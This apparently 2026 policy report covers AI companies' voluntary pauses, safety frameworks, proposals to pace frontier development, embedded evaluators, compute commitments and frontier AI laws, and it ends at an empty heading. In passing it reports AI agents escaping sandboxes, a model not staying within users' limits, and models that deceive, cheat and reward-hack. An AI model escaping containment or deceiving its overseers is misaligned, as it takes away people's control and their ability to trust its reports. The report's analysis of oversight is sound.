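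Meta's delay is a counterexample to the claim that only a mission lock produces caution, but Zuckerberg is the main source for it. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he does not say what the extra work found or which dangers worried Meta. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent, a product that people would have to trust with their affairs. Zuckerberg called the delay the right thing "for people and for us", so it does not show what he would do if safety and Meta's interests conflicted.

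The sample is also small, with only five companies, two of which have a lock, and the main evidence covers less than a year. If legal form had no effect on how carefully the companies behaved, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two with locks ranked as the most careful, so even that result would prove little. Founders who worry about safety are also more likely to set up a lock, just as Danish founders donate companies that are already doing well.

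A company's legal form determines who could overrule a chief executive who wanted to release a model. If Zuckerberg had decided to release Muse early, Meta's other shareholders could not have outvoted him. Anthropic's board could overrule Amodei, and OpenAI's safety committee could overrule Altman.

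## Can AI companies slow down by their own choice?

AI companies delayed models or paused work several times in 2026 without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic also have written rules about when to hold a model back, and in the autumn both proposed that the whole industry slow down together. These steps have allowed some extra time for safety work, but the companies can change the rules whenever keeping them becomes too expensive.

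### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of rules that a company publishes for handling dangerous abilities in its own models. The company sets a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add certain protections before going further. These might be filters that block questions about pathogens, or tighter security around the model's weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy it. Senior staff then review the test results and protections and decide whether to continue.

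Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on openness, with Anthropic publishing roadmaps of its planned safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

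Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the world might end up less safe if a careful company stopped while others carried on. The argument is serious, but the new rule offers little protection in a close race. If every company promised to pause only when it was well ahead, none would pause when they were level, which is when the danger is highest in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

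Models that reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework need protections before release, and models that reach the "Critical" threshold also need them during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but it has promised to announce any such change.

OpenAI also has a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Senate Bill 53. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The California law requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, and the state can fine them if they don't, so a company has a reason to promise less in that document.

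### What the companies stopped in 2026

The table lists the main delays and pauses. As far as outsiders can tell, the company's own leaders made each decision, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may have had a part in OpenAI's.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | Until June | The model's hacking ability | Probably "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Amodei |
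| Meta, disclosed in September | Release of Muse | Several months | Safety and security | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | A model's escape from its sandbox | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the exercises | Better security and alignment | Not disclosed |
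| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Another agent's escape | "A real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | The model did not reliably stay within users' limits | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | "Very substantial", according to Amodei |
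| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse | Not disclosed |

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after something had gone wrong. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved staff and computing power towards safety as part of the August pause. By contrast, Amodei says no incident or suspected incident led to Anthropic's November delay.

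Anthropic used the extra time from a delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number is little evidence of how serious the issues were, but the fixes show that a company can do useful work during a delay.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so the length of the delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account by a software developer, points out that Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and described the delay as caution. The prospectus is good evidence against that, since Anthropic gave the same security reason there and a false statement to investors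 could lead to lawsuits.

It is also hard to measure how much the delay hurt Anthropic. METR, which examined the company's internal data between August and October, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did at the old pace. But Anthropic kept selling and improving its existing models, and released two new ones on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

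Anthropic's rivals did not all slow down at the same time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay may therefore have reduced the risk from its own next model without slowing the industry much.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes that request and suggests that the United States may do well to start with its own rules before any international agreement.

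In September, Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

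His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

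Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

### OpenAI's yardstick

Companies that agree on a limit need a way to tell when a model has reached it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

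perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be about 2.8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

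Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain perplexity until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027 and fears that safety work will not keep up.

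Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the proposal eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They call for developers to show that they have enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

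A single number that changes gradually would be easier to compare than each company's own tests for dangerous abilities. But the companies would have to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training. They would also have to adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions and so tends to score worse.

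More seriously, a model can become more capable without predicting text any better, because companies train it further after pretraining, give it software tools and let it reason for longer. The European Union's threshold for computing power has the same weakness. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model follows instructions. Pachocki would use other measurements alongside it, which could help, but agreeing on them would bring back many of the arguments that using a single number was supposed to avoid.

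Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not propose a first limit, someone to check it, or a penalty for crossing it. So far, OpenAI has described a kind of agreement without offering terms that a rival could accept or reject.

### Amodei's speed limit

On the same day, 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed rules for a future American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include risk assessments before training, mandatory outside testing and a power to block models that lack adequate protections. His most original idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. After training a more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. He says this would give people time to study the new model, and compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in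 a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic will start with a 14-day restriction on how it uses a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it can use it for alignment, security and other safety work.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach extremely dangerous levels. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 84 days. The legal version, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. By Amodei's standard, the legal version might be long enough, but the voluntary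 one is not.

Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back by only seven days. The wait could still be worthwhile if evaluators found a serious fault during it, because a faulty model is easier to fix before it has written much of the code for the next one. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

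Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as which, and has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the new model. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could check this fairly easily.

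### How embedded evaluators work

Outside testers have usually had brief access to a finished model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can also examine how it trains its models, whether it keeps its promises and how it handles incidents. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of what outsiders can learn from such access. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought about 80 per cent of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. They said the evidence from employees was hard to interpret. The findings were awkward for a company about to list its shares, and outsiders could not have reached them by testing finished models. But Tech Trenches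 reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, and their terms differ:

- Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.
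- Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for the public as well as for the company.
- METR will carry out a narrower version of an assessment it proposed in October, which looked at the worst that a company's AI agents could plausibly do.
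- Goodfire will use its tools for examining the inside of a model to monitor training runs and trace unwanted behaviour.

Several researchers say this falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That rule could easily discourage worried employees from coming forward, and OpenAI's staff, not its senior leaders, had noticed the agents' strange activity before the Hugging Face breach.

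OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its own arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026) gives what seems the fairest judgement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks the four evaluators are credible and welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. He thinks it plainly fails to meet Altman's promise, but may satisfy the weaker wording of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

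Evaluators also need to publish their findings without the company choosing which ones the public sees. A company has good reasons to hide some details, such as a security weakness that a thief could exploit. OpenAI's protocols give it time to respond to findings before publication and include a process for settling disputes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be independent while the company has the final say over much of what investigators examine. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Evaluators could make a simple improvement by stating how much the company removed and whether the removals changed their conclusions.

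Money and personal ties create further conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees could lose its client by writing a harsh report. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Goodfire has a different conflict, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and it will now work inside Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI's protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts and include cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight from one side to the other.

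Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, goes much further. It claims that nearly all the available evaluators belong to a small movement that Anthropic's founders and funders helped to build, so mandatory evaluation would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. The article offers little evidence for its claims about personal relationships, but AI safety is a small field and many of its experts do know one another. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having a public body choose the evaluators and charge every company a fee. American national banks already pay for the agency that examines them, and they can't withhold payment over a report they dislike.

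### Competition law

A company can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but rivals who agree to delay together run a legal risk. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing beyond a certain perplexity for six months, a court might treat the agreement as two large sellers limiting what they offer. The subscribers who sued several AI companies in September make a similar argument.

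Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could reply that their agreement sets a safety standard and leaves them free to compete in other ways, and courts are more lenient toward such standards. But a limit on how good a product may be is much closer to a limit on competition than a shared testing method is.

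In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, who pause related work until suitable precautions are in place. They consider four versions, in which developers act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, let one auditor test everybody's models, or follow a law that requires the pause. They conclude that the idea is promising but that its supporters must find a way to carry it out without violating competition law.

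A slowdown based on public pressure carries the least legal risk of the three options that don't require a law, because each company makes its own decision. It is also the easiest to abandon. A collective agreement would be firmer but more exposed to lawsuits, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. David Sacks is right that a lab can slow down without an exemption from competition law, but that doesn't help a company that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do.

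### Does voluntary restraint last?

Amodei thinks competition can encourage good behaviour as well as bad, and calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's promise about evaluators is a good example, because it came within hours of Amodei's. But what OpenAI set up two months later was weaker, and Mowshowitz says Anthropic's own evaluators do not have fully employee-like access either. Companies may copy a promise more readily than they do the harder work of carrying it out.

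A joint slowdown also invites free riders, because a company gains from its rivals' caution even if it is not careful itself. Under the proposals of 30 November, the companies could punish one that broke an agreement only through a law that does not yet exist.

The clearest example of a failed promise is Anthropic's pledge to pause. The company kept the pledge for more than two years while it could meet the conditions, then removed it when its leaders thought that keeping it might mean falling behind. Anthropic was open about the change, so critics could hold it to account, but nobody could have stopped it. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by Tech Trenches.

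Critics also say that leading companies use caution to hold back rivals, since smaller challengers can least afford testing and delays. Hot Air adds that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, so the definition would cover companies using only 1 per cent as much computing power. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. His reply is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold, and a higher one would be an easy way to prove the critics wrong.

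Other evidence fits less well with the charge that the company was trying to trap its competitors. Tech Trenches reports that the same draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company trying to trap its competitors would probably have asked for a stronger power. The draft looks more like the work of a company that wanted light rules for everyone, including itself, and it makes the much tougher essay six weeks later harder to take at face value.

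Anthropic also delayed its training without a promise from OpenAI or Google to do the same. That is some evidence of sincerity, because a six-week delay gives rivals a chance to catch up. But Anthropic's leaders chose a delay they believed the company could withstand, and they alone will decide in January whether it has lasted long enough.

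## Who can limit the spending and the data centres?

How long an AI company can afford to wait depends partly on what it owes. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed or planned computing deals worth many times their yearly revenue. Directors, lenders, investors, suppliers, regulators and voters can all limit this expansion, regardless of what any particular model can do, though few of them are thinking about dangerous models.

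### What the companies plan to spend

Anthropic's contractual commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, up from the $895 billion it had disclosed eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI's figures, by contrast, are forecasts from a presentation that the Financial Times saw, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

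| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion, from October 2026 | $856 billion, from January 2026 |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $36 billion expected in 2026 |
| Money available | $131.8 billion at the end of September, plus $107.3 billion from selling shares in November | $122 billion raised in March, likely to run out by 2028 |

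Nearly all the rest of Anthropic's commitments fall between 2031 and 2045. The total could still rise or fall. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it comes from contracts that allow termination or depend on conditions, such as a supplier securing finance, a site or a regulator's approval. The total also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

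In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in cash in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that it later raised that forecast to $17 billion and then $25 billion. OpenAI is now on course for $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

### How much growth this assumes

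Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, going by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). To keep to that ratio, it would need average revenue of

$106 billion ÷ 0.55 = $193 billion a year.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Growth of about 54 per cent a year until the end of 2030 would produce the required average. Anthropic grew almost that much in the third quarter alone, but by the end of 2030 it would be earning about $420 billion a year, which only a handful of companies in the world do now. If it spent all its revenue on these contracts, with nothing left for staff, it would need to grow about 22 per cent a year.

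OpenAI expects its revenue to grow about 77 per cent a year, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even then, it would spend $278 billion more than it earned over the five years, because it also plans $262 billion of other spending, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026).

### Directors and finance chiefs

A company's board normally approves its largest contracts, and its finance chief tells the directors whether it can pay for them. The directors also have to consider the risk of buying too little. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2025 and had to limit free use and raise some prices. Amodei says the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. It therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its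 forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. That is a sensible rule, but the people making the forecasts also want the chips.

There is little public evidence of a board turning down AI spending. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues she was worried the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. It also reported that directors had questioned Altman's efforts to obtain more computing power. Altman and Friar denied that they disagreed. The directors did not stop the plans from growing. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

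The bodies that protect the two companies' missions have no clear authority over this spending. OpenAI's safety committee oversees safety and security, but a chip contract looks like a financial decision even when it commits the company to years of scaling. Anthropic's trustees may receive advance notice of the largest deals, but they cannot veto them.

### Lenders with a guarantee

Lenders are usually stricter than shareholders, because they earn the same interest whether a company does fairly well or extremely well. A guarantee gives them less reason to be strict. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic doesn't pay, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price,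 according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment was resold for $15 billion. Broadcom would pay $14 billion (72.5 per cent of $40 billion, minus $15 billion), and the lenders would lose $11 billion instead of $25 billion. The lenders should still ask questions because they could lose money, but Broadcom carries much of the risk and also profits from the original sale.

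Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if the company grows too slowly. Broadcom has agreed to provide up to $42 billion for lease payments through notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If it had borrowed the full amount, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year. A long pause could therefore raise Anthropic's borrowing costs while it was losing revenue.

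### Suppliers and the stock market

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Google was due to own about 13 per cent of the company after the listing and has guaranteed $19 billion of Anthropic's data centre leases, according to Mint. Shareholders ordinarily worry when a company spends too much, but those that are also suppliers receive some of that spending as revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build competing models. They could restrain Anthropic by limiting its access to computing power, though they might do so to help their own models rather than to protect the public.

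Listing on the stock market has made Anthropic's spending easier to see. The company blacked out the total in the prospectus it published on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It disclosed the figure a week later, and investors still paid more than its initial price range. Not all investors judge the company's spending, because index-tracking funds buy shares automatically. One research firm expects these funds to account for up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*.

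Investors have more power when a company needs to raise more money. They cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can refuse to buy new shares or lend. OpenAI is more exposed to such a refusal than Anthropic, because the money it raised in March may run out by 2028 and it is planning for large cash losses after that.

### Do the contracts make it harder to pause?

Many of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the chips. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. Payments of $70.7 billion are due in the year from October 2026, and Anthropic would still owe them during a pause.

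A pause in training would not waste all of that money, however. Anthropic uses the same chips for research and for customers, and customers have wanted more computing power than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. During a pause it could switch some of those chips to paying customers, which might raise revenue for a while. Halting releases would cost more if customers moved to a rival's newer model, and halting sales would cost more still.

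The 2026 pauses are some evidence that commitments on this scale do not prevent short delays. Anthropic postponed its next training run despite commitments of about $900 billion, and OpenAI paused training twice while losing billions of dollars. But these were fairly easy tests, because both companies kept selling their existing models and Anthropic had enough money to pay the next year's bills more than three times over.

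A long pause would be harder. If six months without progress delayed OpenAI's whole revenue plan by six months, its 2030 revenue would be about $263 billion instead of $350 billion, assuming steady growth of 77 per cent a year. Its payments for computing would not necessarily fall too. Anthropic has already warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It would then have to pay or renegotiate contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with no new models to sell.

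These contracts are quite likely to be renegotiated in the long run. Corey Quinn, an expert on cloud spending, told CNBC that Anthropic's ten-year deal with Amazon would almost certainly change well before it ended. Directors could also ask for contracts that are easier to leave. Anthropic's agreements with xAI, valued at up to $84.5 billion in an earlier version of the prospectus, could largely be cancelled on 90 days' notice. Suppliers probably charge more for that freedom, but a company that promises to pause when necessary has a good reason to pay for it.

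### Permits, power and voters

A data centre needs land, building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, so local officials can block one even if the company's board, lenders and investors all want it. Connecting a large site may also require new power lines, which other customers may end up paying for. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between American states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres, but it is still working out what to do about computing power it leases in existing ones.

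The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten states voted on 41 local data centre measures on 3 November and supported new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development, even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, by one activist group's estimate.

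Some of the measures ban construction, while others last only 180 days. One in Kansas puts a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A common limit in the Midwest is 25 megawatts. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, which would take more than 140 sites of that size.

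Data centres also featured in the campaigns for higher office. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). It is hard to tell how many votes the issue moved, and Keith Durkin, an Ohio professor whose university found that 55 per cent of the state's adults opposed data centres in their communities, urged caution about attributing the results to it (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

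These limits can slow AI companies, but they are a clumsy way to deal with dangerous models. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, water and land. A power cap applies equally to a data centre that trains frontier models and one that stores hospital records, and a developer can look for another town. State law often protects projects that are already approved, so the measures mainly affect future construction. The National Law Review notes that existing sites may become more valuable as a result. Companies that already have plenty of capacity could benefit, while smaller rivals would find it harder to catch up.

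### Private loss or public risk?

In November 2025, Friar suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make AI chips cheaper to finance. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place.

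Sacks treats failure as a private loss. Anthropic's shareholders had a chance to read about the risks, and its suppliers chose to sign the contracts. If the company failed, other firms could buy its chips and data centres cheaply and keep using them. A promise of rescue would also encourage lenders to finance projects they would otherwise refuse. This is a strong case against guaranteeing a rescue in advance.

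Others argue that a failure might spread. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, says supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co sees "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom and Google would have to make payments under their guarantees while losing a large customer. Pension savers who own technology shares through index funds would also lose money. Much of the $900 billion covers services that suppliers have yet to provide, so a default would not cause an immediate loss of that size.

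Financial trouble could also make AI more dangerous. A company close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a risky release and might survive if the release succeeds. If the company failed anyway, its creditors could press for the sale of its models, and the buyer might have no mission lock or safety framework.

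## What can governments stop, and what have they done?

A county can block a data centre by refusing a permit, whatever the company plans to train there. Officials who regulate AI models usually have less power. Most laws on frontier AI let them demand documents and impose fines. The main exception is in the European Union, where officials have stronger powers over the sale of models but not over their training. The American government has used its strongest powers over AI companies mainly in disputes about military contracts and exports.

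### What the laws allow

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for most American rules. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the state's attorney general ask a court to step in. New York legislators voted for a similar ban in their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, so neither state has a way to stop a release.

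| Law | Trigger | Duty | Power to stop a model | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations; strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, tell the state about risks from internal use | None | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
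| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A safety plan and incident reports, plus an outside audit | None | Fines | 2027 at the earliest |
| California SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | A developer volunteers | Meet the standards of a private body that the state has approved | None, though the body can withdraw its certificate | Loss of some protection in lawsuits | No fixed date |
| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | Someone audits an AI system for a client | The auditor registers with the state and follows rules of conduct | None | Falls on auditors, not developers | 2027 |
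| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering a model in the EU; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

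If a Californian official learns from a company's summary that a model in internal use could help criminals attack power grids, the official can ask whether the company is following its own framework. If the framework allows the company to carry on, the company has broken no rule. If the company has broken its framework, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, general laws instead.

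Disclosure still has some effect. Investors can sue a company that lies in a public document, and an incident report can alert other companies to the same fault. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers might have exposed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI sooner, but only if staff had recognised it as dangerous.

The European Commission can go much further. It can demand information, test a model or have experts test it, and tell the company to reduce a serious risk. It can then have the model restricted or withdrawn, and fine a company that refuses. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. But the AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a recall would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026 and are largely untested.

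The two Californian audit bills could make evidence about a model more trustworthy. SB 813 would reward companies for submitting to outside standards, and AB 1405 would make it easier to identify auditors and hold them to rules. An official would still need another law to act on that evidence.

### The White House Accord

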